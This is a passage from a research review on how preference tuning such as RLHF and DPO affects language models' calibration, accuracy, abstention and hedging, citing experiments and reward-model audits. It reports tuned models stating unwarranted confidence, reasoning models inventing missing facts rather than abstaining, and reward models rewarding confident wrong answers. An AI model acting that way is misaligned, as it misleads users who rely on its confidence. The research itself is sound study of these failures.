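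π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the optimal probability of A is:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
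| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The formula can make a model less accurate because p measures what people prefer. Suppose the reference model is asked when the Forth Bridge opened and gives the correct year, 1890, twice the probability of 1889, but 55% of raters choose the answer with 1889 because it is better written. With β = 0.1, the optimal model gives the wrong year 79% of the time. No choice of exponent fixes this, so raters would have to check the date.

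Even when raters are good judges, the exponent means that preference tuning can make a model more accurate and more consistent but worse calibrated. Suppose there are many questions with two possible answers, one of them right. On each question, 80% of raters prefer the same answer, and that answer is right 80% of the time. A model that matched the raters' proportions would be well calibrated. It would be right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and two runs would agree 68% of the time. The optimal model at β = 0.1 almost always gives the majority's answer, so it is right 80% of the time and almost perfectly consistent. But its confidence is nearly 100%, about 20 points above its accuracy.

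Some sharpening is desirable. One argument for it is Rafailov and colleagues' example of the misconception that half of all people hold. Slocum and colleagues also note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error, in which case exaggerating the majority's view works like taking a vote.

With more than two answers, the majority's lead over the runner-up matters more than its size. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality in which four options get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model found all four equally likely, the optimal model at β = 0.1 would choose the most popular one 99.996% of the time, compared with 88% if the other 45% of people all chose the same alternative. This version of the formula assumes that one set of rewards can explain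 everybody's choices. That assumption fails if, for example, most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes these problems. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, also trace a bias to that penalty, and show that it persists even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They argue that stopping training early cannot entirely remove the bias, because the target itself is biased. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only resists it.

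The formula supports the last of these accounts. As β shrinks toward zero, the penalty disappears and the collapse becomes total. Xiao and colleagues themselves prove that without any penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the model to give only the majority's answer. The valid complaint about the KL penalty is that a single number, β, controls both how concentrated the answers are and how closely the model follows its reference.

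### Where the formula may not apply

Real training may stop far short of the optimum. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) measured how often tuned models give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Many leading models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of what perfect optimization would achieve, and DPO rarely reversed the reference model's ranking of two answers. If the reference model ranks 1890 higher, a slight preference for a well-written answer with the date 1889 might therefore fail to reverse that ranking, even though the formula predicts that it would.

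The formula also assumes that the model can learn the share p for each pair from training. If a pair has only one judgment, the observed share is 100%, and the DPO loss for that pair keeps falling as the two probabilities move further apart. The length of training and what the model learns from other pairs limit this separation, but the formula includes neither. Its figures are therefore best taken as showing the direction of the effects and giving reason to expect large ones, not as forecasts for any particular model.

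Even a model that reached the optimum might not be overconfident about facts. The formula applies to complete responses, and raters are often choosing between wordings. If they prefer "It opened in 1890" to "1890", tuning can concentrate nearly all the probability on the full sentence without changing the total probability of answers that give that year. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling many answers and grouping them by meaning before measuring confidence, and they report that instruction-tuned models are still less well calibrated than base models.

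The objective contains no term that compares a model's stated confidence, such as "I'm 90% sure", with how often the model is right. Like any other text, such a phrase becomes more likely with training if raters prefer answers that include it. Overconfidence in a released assistant is not enough to confirm the theory, since *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds that supervised instruction tuning also causes it.

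### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues propose giving the two jobs of the KL penalty separate controls. A KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus an entropy. The cross-entropy is high when the tuned model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely, and the entropy is high when the tuned model spreads its probability over many answers. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximizes

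average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

and its optimum for two answers is

π(A)/π(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B))^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. A larger α flattens the distribution over whole answers but doesn't change which answers are more likely than others. For two answers that were equally likely before training, with β = 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the preferred answer's share of their combined probability from 99.9999% to 99.9% if 80% of raters prefer it, and from 88% to 73% if 55% do. With α = 1, that share equals the proportion of raters who prefer the answer.

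Raising β to 1 in ordinary RLHF would also reduce the raters' influence, but the reference model's odds would then count as much as theirs. If the reference model favored one answer by two to one and 80% of raters favored the other, the trained model would give the raters' choice a probability of 67%. Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0.1 would give it 79%.

Slocum and colleagues call the α = 1 model well calibrated, meaning that its answers match the distribution of preferences in its training data. If 80% of raters prefer a misconception, the model will state it about 80% of the time. The method stops the model from exaggerating majority preferences, but it cannot make those preferences evidence about facts.

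They also tested calibration in the usual sense, by comparing confidence with accuracy. They took a version of Mistral-7B that had already gone through SFT and trained it on a large preference dataset with either DPO or Soft Preference Learning. They then tested the models on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Confidence was the probability the model gave to each answer letter, rescaled so that the probabilities of the four letters added up to 1.

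DPO made calibration significantly worse than it was after SFT. Raising α above β reduced the calibration error, and fairly small increases brought it below its level after SFT. Accuracy stayed close to DPO's, and was slightly higher when α was only a little above β. The comparison starts from the same model and changes only the preference training, so it is good evidence that the balance between entropy and reward affects calibration. However, it covers only one small model and only the probabilities of single letters.

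Temperature scaling, a simpler fix, might have worked as well on these tests. It flattens next-token probabilities after training, and Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that it corrects overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, does better on longer answers. When they raised the token temperature to 1.4, a DPO model began to produce strings of nonsense, while a Soft Preference Learning model with α set to twice β stayed mostly coherent.

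Flatter probabilities still made the model less accurate when it had one attempt to write out a solution. On the easier problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, the DPO model was right on 34% of single attempts, while the model trained with Soft Preference Learning, with α at 1.2 times β, was right on 22%. On the hardest problems, where the model needed only one correct solution in 128 attempts, setting α at 1.1 times β raised the success rate from 49% to 58%. Most people ask a factual question once, so for them the variety that helps over repeated attempts mostly means more wrong answers and less consistency.

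### How DPO strengthens answers that nobody preferred

The DPO loss depends only on how probable the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so it falls even if the preferred answer's probability halves, as long as the rejected answer's drops to a quarter. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell after DPO, including on test data. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall in preferred answers "likelihood displacement" and notes that it can be harmless or catastrophic, depending on which other answers become more probable.

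Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, argue that the missing probability moves to whatever was already most likely under the model, which they call the squeezing effect. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. When a training step pushes one token down, it also raises the scores of all the other tokens, each in proportion to its current probability. The most likely of them gets the largest increase, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, less likely tokens can lose probability even though their scores rose.

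Suppose a rejected answer contains the words "The Forth Bridge opened in", and treat each year as a single token. Here is the effect of one large step (with a step size of 1 in Ren and Sutherland's equations) that pushes down either an unlikely year or the likeliest one:

| Next token | Before | After pushing down 1980 | After pushing down 1889 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 (wrong) | 60% | 68% | 44% |
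| 1890 (right) | 30% | 25% | 44% |
| 1964 (wrong) | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| 1980 (wrong) | 1% | 0.2% | 1% |

Raters were right to reject 1980, but penalizing it lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, while another wrong year gains eight points and the correct year loses five. Penalizing 1889, which the model was likely to output, raises the correct year's probability instead.

The table leaves out the upward push on the preferred answer, which cancels the squeezing when both answers share the same preceding text. Real answers usually diverge after a few words, and Ren and Sutherland argue that the squeezing then persists, though they leave the interaction between the upward and downward pushes to future work.

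They tested the idea on small models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. During DPO, nearly every answer they tracked became less likely, including rephrasings of the preferred one. Only the sequence made up of the model's top choice at each position became more likely, with its total log-probability rising from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The squeezing was stronger after longer SFT, because the model's probabilities were already more concentrated when DPO began.

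The closed-form optimum shifts probability toward the answers that raters prefer. Squeezing shifts it toward the answer that was already most probable under the model, whether or not any rater has seen it. This makes the model more accurate and consistent when that answer is right, but when it is wrong, the model repeats the error more consistently and with higher confidence.

The size of the effect depends on how developers choose the rejected answers. It is worst when the model would rarely write those answers itself, as is often the case with fixed datasets. RLHF scores answers that the model has just generated, so it should suffer less from squeezing, although its optimum is just as concentrated. Ren and Sutherland reduced the problem by including the rejected answers in SFT, so that they were no longer unlikely when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat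 those of a normally trained one in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. These comparisons measured general quality, not accuracy or calibration. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that also process images, likewise attributes squeezing to poorly controlled training against rejected answers, not to preference optimization as such.

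Ren and Sutherland also suggest how a model could come to answer one question with a fact from another, though their evidence comes from SFT, not DPO. They measured how likely a model was to answer one training question with the answer to a different one. This probability kept rising throughout SFT, even though the model never saw the two together. Training on an answer makes it more likely after its own question and, to a lesser extent, after others. A model that learns that the Tay Bridge opened in 1887 could thus become more likely to give 1887 for the Forth Bridge.

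This is a hypothesis about hallucination, since Ren and Sutherland measured probabilities, not how often models gave the mismatched answers. Those answers became less likely during DPO, as did almost everything else. But if SFT had already made a borrowed fact the model's top choice, squeezing should make it even more likely.

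## Comparisons of the same models before and after tuning

Researchers can see how far real training moves a model toward the RLHF optimum by testing it before and after tuning. Most such studies compare a base model with the released assistant, which measures only the combined effect of all the tuning stages. A few test the model after each stage.

### The view in 2023

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) mainly studies base models, and later researchers cite it as evidence that these are well calibrated. It also reports a quick test of an RLHF model, which looked very miscalibrated. Raising the model's temperature to 2.5 on every task largely fixed the problem. At that temperature, a 99% probability on one of two answers falls to 86%. Since the same setting worked on several tasks, RLHF had probably exaggerated the model's existing preferences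 among answers more than it had changed their order. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

In 2023, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training, and the match was clearly worse afterwards.

Outsiders generally couldn't see the token probabilities of the leading assistants, so Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had the models state their confidence. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on trivia, science exam questions and TruthfulQA. They asked each question ten times and used the share of runs that gave the most common answer as a stand-in for token probability. They then compared that share with a probability the model wrote beside its answer.

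Stating a confidence cut ChatGPT's ECE from 0.14 to 0.07 on trivia. On the science questions, it barely helped ChatGPT (0.26 to 0.23) and made both versions of Claude worse calibrated. Having the model list four guesses, with a probability for each, worked much better, lowering ECE on the science questions to 0.065 for ChatGPT and from 0.22 to 0.06 for GPT-4. So part of the advantage attributed to stated confidence came from considering alternatives, which also reduces overconfidence in humans. On TruthfulQA, both models still had an ECE of about 0.20 even with four guesses.

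Tian and colleagues also compared Llama 2 70B before and after tuning, and found that its token probabilities were generally less well calibrated after tuning. By the end of 2023, the usual view was that base models are well calibrated, that RLHF makes their token probabilities less so, and that asking a model to state its confidence recovers some of the lost calibration. Later work supports the first claim well, but the other two need more qualification.

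### Six open models, with and without the chat format

A released assistant differs from its base model both in its parameters and in how people prompt it. Chat software puts each message into a template with special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Earlier comparisons usually changed both the parameters and the prompt format at once. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated them by testing six open models in three conditions: the base model, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with the chat format. The questions came from MMLU, and confidence was the probability the model assigned to each answer letter.

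| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with chat format | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
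| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points, from 0.06 to 0.19. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Tuning therefore caused most of the average rise in ECE, but in Llama 3.1 8B the split was nearly even, with 5.1 points from tuning and 4.9 from the chat format. That model's Brier score also worsened, from 0.171 to 0.189 after tuning and 0.201 with the chat format, even though better accuracy should have improved it.

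All six models became more accurate and worse calibrated after tuning, as theory suggests. ECE rose by 0.05 in Llama 3.1 70B but by 0.36 in Gemma 3 4B, and in each family calibration worsened more in the smaller model. Because developers use different training recipes, the differences between families may have little to do with preference tuning in particular.

The ECE of 0.24 reported for Qwen3 4B looks like a score for the chosen answer alone, although the paper describes it as covering all four options. If the model put 100% on one option every time and was right on 73% of questions, its ECE would be 0.27 over the chosen option and 0.135 over all four. If the reported score covers only the chosen answer, the tuned Qwen3 4B and both tuned Gemma models put close to 100% on nearly every answer they give.

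### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues next used three methods to ask the models how sure they were. They asked whether an answer was correct and read the probability of "true", asked for a percentage, and asked for a level from "very low" to "very high". They supplied the answers themselves. In the chat format, they put each of the four options in turn into the assistant's message, as though the model had given it, and then asked about it.

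The tuned models were again worse calibrated than the base models. Their average ECE was 0.61 for stated percentages, against 0.22 for letter probabilities in the previous experiment, but the two scores measure different things. The stated-percentage test mostly measures the confidence a model states in a wrong answer that someone has attributed to it. Three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that states 90% confidence in each has an ECE of 0.65. The higher ECE for stated percentages seems to reverse what Tian and colleagues found, but they measured confidence in the model's own preferred answer, so both results can be right.

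Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether the models' confidence in an answer depended on whose it was by moving the same option into the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for stated levels. With stated percentages, the gap was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. A model's four confidences for one question should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's, depending on how the researchers asked.

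The same pattern appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods. Sycophancy, the known tendency of language models to agree with the user, should have pushed the results the other way.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers chose it. They didn't test this explanation, and the prompts differed in wording as well as speaker, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". The experiment also can't show whether preference tuning causes the bias, because the researchers tested only tuned models.

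The finding suggests a remedy that needs no retraining: take the model's answer, present it as the user's, and then ask how likely it is to be correct. Average ECE on MMLU changed as follows:

| How the model gave its confidence | Base model | Tuned, answer shown as its own | Tuned, answer shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
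| Stated level | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Anyone can easily apply the remedy by pasting an answer into a new conversation, but it may not help much in spotting errors. When three quarters of the options are wrong, anything that lowers confidence in every option improves the score. Reporting 25% for every option would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.19. With the remedy, the tuned models' average Brier scores were 0.21, 0.35 and 0.18. Only the last, from stated levels, beat that uninformative strategy, and only slightly. With stated levels, both Qwen3 models scored about 0.06, far better than the average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show directly whether the remedy helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

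### Is SFT or preference tuning responsible?

These comparisons can't show which stage of tuning causes the damage. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute it to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open base model, on either Alpaca (instructions and answers generated by a GPT model) or OpenAssistant (conversations written by volunteers). They measured calibration on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

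Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) generally worsened calibration, and that longer training worsened it further. Training on the Alpaca dataset did more harm than training on OpenAssistant, perhaps because Alpaca's examples are less varied. On MMLU, one pass through OpenAssistant improved calibration, but further passes reversed the gain. The researchers then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model, using answers that GPT-4 had ranked, and found no significant further loss of calibration, even after three passes.

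That result is weaker evidence than it seems that RLHF does not harm calibration. To save computing, Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. Their SFT experiments had shown that LoRA limits damage to calibration, so it may have protected the model here too, and RLHF that trained all the parameters might have had a different result. The model was also already badly calibrated when RLHF began.

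By contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues found that Mistral-7B was significantly miscalibrated after SFT and DPO, while the base model and the version with only SFT were better calibrated. This agrees with the result from Slocum and colleagues, who measured confidence using the probabilities of answer letters. Nakkiran and colleagues instead sampled 50 answers to each question, had another model group them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the confidence.

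Because different wordings of the same answer are counted together, a preference for one phrasing can't explain the miscalibration. The measure is also close to answer consistency, because it records how often repeated runs agree. When a model is overconfident on this measure, its runs agree more often than they are correct.

In more than 650 tests of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including the very small ones. Many of the tuned models were not, and these were typically overconfident. But when tuned models wrote out their reasoning first, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder mathematics problems.

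Writing out reasoning also made the base models underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer on GSM8K was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 runs. That fits the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, since a model can't easily predict the result of a long calculation before it starts writing. Most current assistants reason before they answer difficult questions, so comparing one of them with a base model that answers immediately mixes the effect of reasoning with that of tuning.

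A more recent experiment seems at first to settle the question. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, took Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trained copies of it by SFT, by DPO, and by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. All three used the same training examples from the same question sets. For classification and multiple-choice questions, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, it was the probability of "yes" when the model judged its own answer. The averages over seven tests were:

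| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO make models' confidence less reliable, but in their own results expected calibration error (ECE) fell under both methods, and AUROC worsened only under DPO. They attribute the fall in ECE to better accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy if confidence stays the same. That explains much of the fall, but not on TriviaQA, where DPO lowered accuracy slightly, from 54.2% to 53.3%, and ECE still fell from 0.255 to 0.172.

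The DPO model rarely expressed intermediate confidence. On TriviaQA, its confidence was near zero for the lowest 40% of its answers, though between 14% and 27% of them were right, and near 100% for the top half, where accuracy ranged from 62% to 90%. The original model was nearly as extreme, which is consistent with its developers having already used reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that more DPO didn't fix a model whose confidence was already too extreme, but it can't show what DPO does to a well-calibrated model.

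The preference pairs are a bigger problem, and they make these results weak evidence about DPO on ordinary preferences. In real preference data, people or AI judges choose between two plausible answers. Here, the preferred answer was always the SFT training answer, and the rejected one was a wrong label picked at random or, for trivia and mathematics, an empty string. Preferring an answer to an empty string gives no information about which answer is true. The model would also rarely produce an empty string itself, and squeezing should be worst when the rejected answer is unlikely.

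The success of SFT seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but the two studies used SFT for different purposes. Zhu and colleagues taught a base model to write like an assistant. Xie and colleagues trained on the same kind of questions as in the test, and included examples in which the model had to judge whether its own answer was right. Because SFT uses logarithmic loss, that training rewards accurate probabilities on the same task as the test.

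SFT made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues built a system that did so only when confidence fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because so few answers had intermediate confidence. After SFT, the share rose from 2% to 84% over the same range. At a threshold of 0.7, the system achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy while looking up documents for 58% of the questions.

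These studies provide fairly good evidence that DPO itself can harm calibration, but most of that evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter base model. The evidence on RLHF alone is thinner, and SFT can harm calibration without RLHF or DPO.

Much of the loss of calibration seems to be reversible, whichever tuning stage causes it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses base models to correct the confidence of tuned ones, without needing labeled answers. The method cut ECE on medical exam questions from 0.25 to 0.05 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned with SFT and DPO. It also cut GPT-4o's ECE from 0.21 to 0.07, using Gemma 3 12B as the base model. Like the temperature adjustment by Kadavath and colleagues, these results suggest that tuned models often keep useful information about their uncertainty, even though their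 raw confidence is too high.

### Accuracy and abstention

The evidence on accuracy is more favorable to tuning than the evidence on calibration, and a model can become less calibrated without producing more falsehoods. The GPT-4 report showed a loss of calibration after post-training but also credited post-training with better results on measures of factuality. All six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested answered more MMLU questions correctly after tuning. Some of that gain may come from learning to follow the question format, since a base model can store a fact and still fail to pick the right letter.

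Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared preference-tuning methods with one another and with SFT. They first trained LLaMA-7B with SFT, then trained separate copies of that model with RLHF, DPO and two related methods, including KTO, which learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable instead of from pairs. On prompts like those in training, all the methods scored about the same for factuality. On less familiar prompts, DPO and KTO scored highest, and SFT alone did worst.

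This is evidence against the idea that preference tuning must reduce accuracy to improve style, but the measure of factuality is loose. For most prompts, a larger model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer in accuracy and completeness, so a fuller answer could score well without containing fewer errors. The judge agreed with human raters on 77.6% of factuality comparisons. Oddly, DPO's answers scored as more factual at high temperatures. Janiak and colleagues suspect that win rates in earlier studies partly reflected qualities such as style and conciseness.

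Tülu 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released the model after each stage of training. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested these versions on questions that a model shouldn't answer outright because they have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. For example, a model can't calculate the dose for a dog prescribed 5 mg of medicine per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. Abstention includes saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem. The full benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. An AI judge, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, decided whether each response was an abstention.

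Both SFT and DPO tended to make the model abstain on more of the unanswerable questions and improve its accuracy on the answerable ones. The main exception was questions with missing context, like the one about the dog, where abstention dropped sharply during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues think the training data may have contained too few such examples. Abstention then fell in the final stage, when reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. Results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with these.

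In this one well-documented case, preference tuning made the model more willing to abstain, and rewards for correctness made it less willing. This counts against the idea that preference tuning causes guessing in general. It is consistent with the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models learn to guess when scores give no credit for abstaining. However, recognizing that a question has no answer is different from recognizing that one doesn't know the answer, and a model could improve at the first while still making up facts it doesn't know, such as a person's birthday.

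Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were trained from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, the subjects they had trained on most. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it and solved the resulting problem. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. Both reasoning models were trained to imitate other models' written reasoning, so this comparison, unlike the Tülu one, doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

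The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing when a model should not give a definite answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often on unanswerable questions, without a significant increase in unnecessary abstentions. But they doubt that a prompt fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

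## Audits of raters, reward models and AI judges: whether they penalize doubt

Preference tuning exaggerates any bias in its training signal, so even a slight bias against doubtful wording could produce a model that rarely hedges. Researchers have looked for this bias in human raters, reward models, and the AI judges that increasingly replace people. Most of these audits hold an answer's content fixed, vary how sure it sounds, and check whether the score changes.

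### Human raters

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 texts, most of them written by language models, and a separate group rated the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and they were also the errors that crowdworkers agreed on least, probably because checking facts takes effort.

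The researchers then instructed models to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", without showing the crowdworkers these instructions. They also checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
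| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three kinds of answer in the reverse order of the researchers, even though they were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The table also leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% when the model had to be cautious. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but only a large bias could explain a gap of 22 percentage points.

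Assertive answers got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, an RLHF-trained model, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality. This is weak evidence about RLHF, since the models differed in many other ways.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same bias in four datasets behind an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. Emphatic phrases like "I'm certain" were also more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the data show a bias against doubt but no preference for claims of certainty. Plain statements were preferred most often, and hedged texts won about 9% less often than plain ones. If that means hedged texts lose about 55 comparisons in 100, the formula for the RLHF optimum gives an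 88% preference for the plain version at β = 0.1.

The texts in these datasets differ in more than wording, and a hedge is some evidence that an answer is wrong. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions, 53% of answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of hedged ones. A rater who can't check the facts may therefore be reasonable to mark hedged answers down. This becomes a problem when developers train on those ratings, because a model can then raise its score by dropping the hedge without making the answer more accurate.

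Readers take a missing hedge as a sign of confidence, so a model can seem certain without claiming to be. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities along with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it was emphatic. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

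Further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. In one version, the AI sounded sure of five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, when the AI's wording matched its accuracy. In another version, the AI hedged on five right answers, and players improved from 66% to 98%. The damage from overconfidence therefore lasted longer in this experiment, though it was a small trivia game and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of players.

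### Reward models

Zhou and colleagues also used the reward model trained on those datasets to score short openings without answers. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings corresponds to a 99.7% chance that raters would choose the plain one, far higher than the preference data suggest. Openings without answers are unusual inputs, so the gap may differ in size for full answers.

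Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took about 3,000 pairs of complete answers from RewardBench, a test set in which one answer to each prompt is known to be better. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then put a random score at the end of each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. This let them compare two copies of the same answer that differed only in the score.

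| How often the scorer favored | ArmoRM | Llama 3 8B reward model | Tulu 2 7B (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better answer, with no confidence scores | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| High over low confidence on the better answer | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| High over low confidence on the worse answer | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| The worse answer at high confidence over the better one at low | 59% | 52% | 36% |

A good scorer would favor high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. All three scorers favored high confidence on both, although the bias was much weaker in Tulu 2, a DPO model whose own probabilities serve as its rewards. Adding random confidence scores reversed many of ArmoRM's judgments. It picked the better answer 92% of the time without confidence scores, but only 41% of the time when the better answer had a low score and the worse answer had a high one.

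Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested verbal hedging. They gave five reward models answers to mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge questions, either plain ("The answer is 1890") or with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. They argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank plain right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and plain wrong answers.

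All five reward models generally scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was one model on a set of trivia questions. Hedging the right answers also made them lose more often to unhedged wrong ones, which lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The older reward model that Zhou and colleagues had tested lost the least, 9.4 points, but its accuracy was often close to chance, so it could not fall much. Better reward models have not solved the problem. The four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points, including 27.1 points for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a major reward-model leaderboard at the time.

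Fein and colleagues then corrected the reward models without retraining them. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The correction has three steps:

1. Average h over many hedged answers and, separately, over the same answers without the hedge.
2. Take the difference between the two averages and scale it to length one. This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging.
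3. Subtract the part of h that lies along p, and compute the score from what remains: h − α(p·h)p, where α = 1 removes that part completely.

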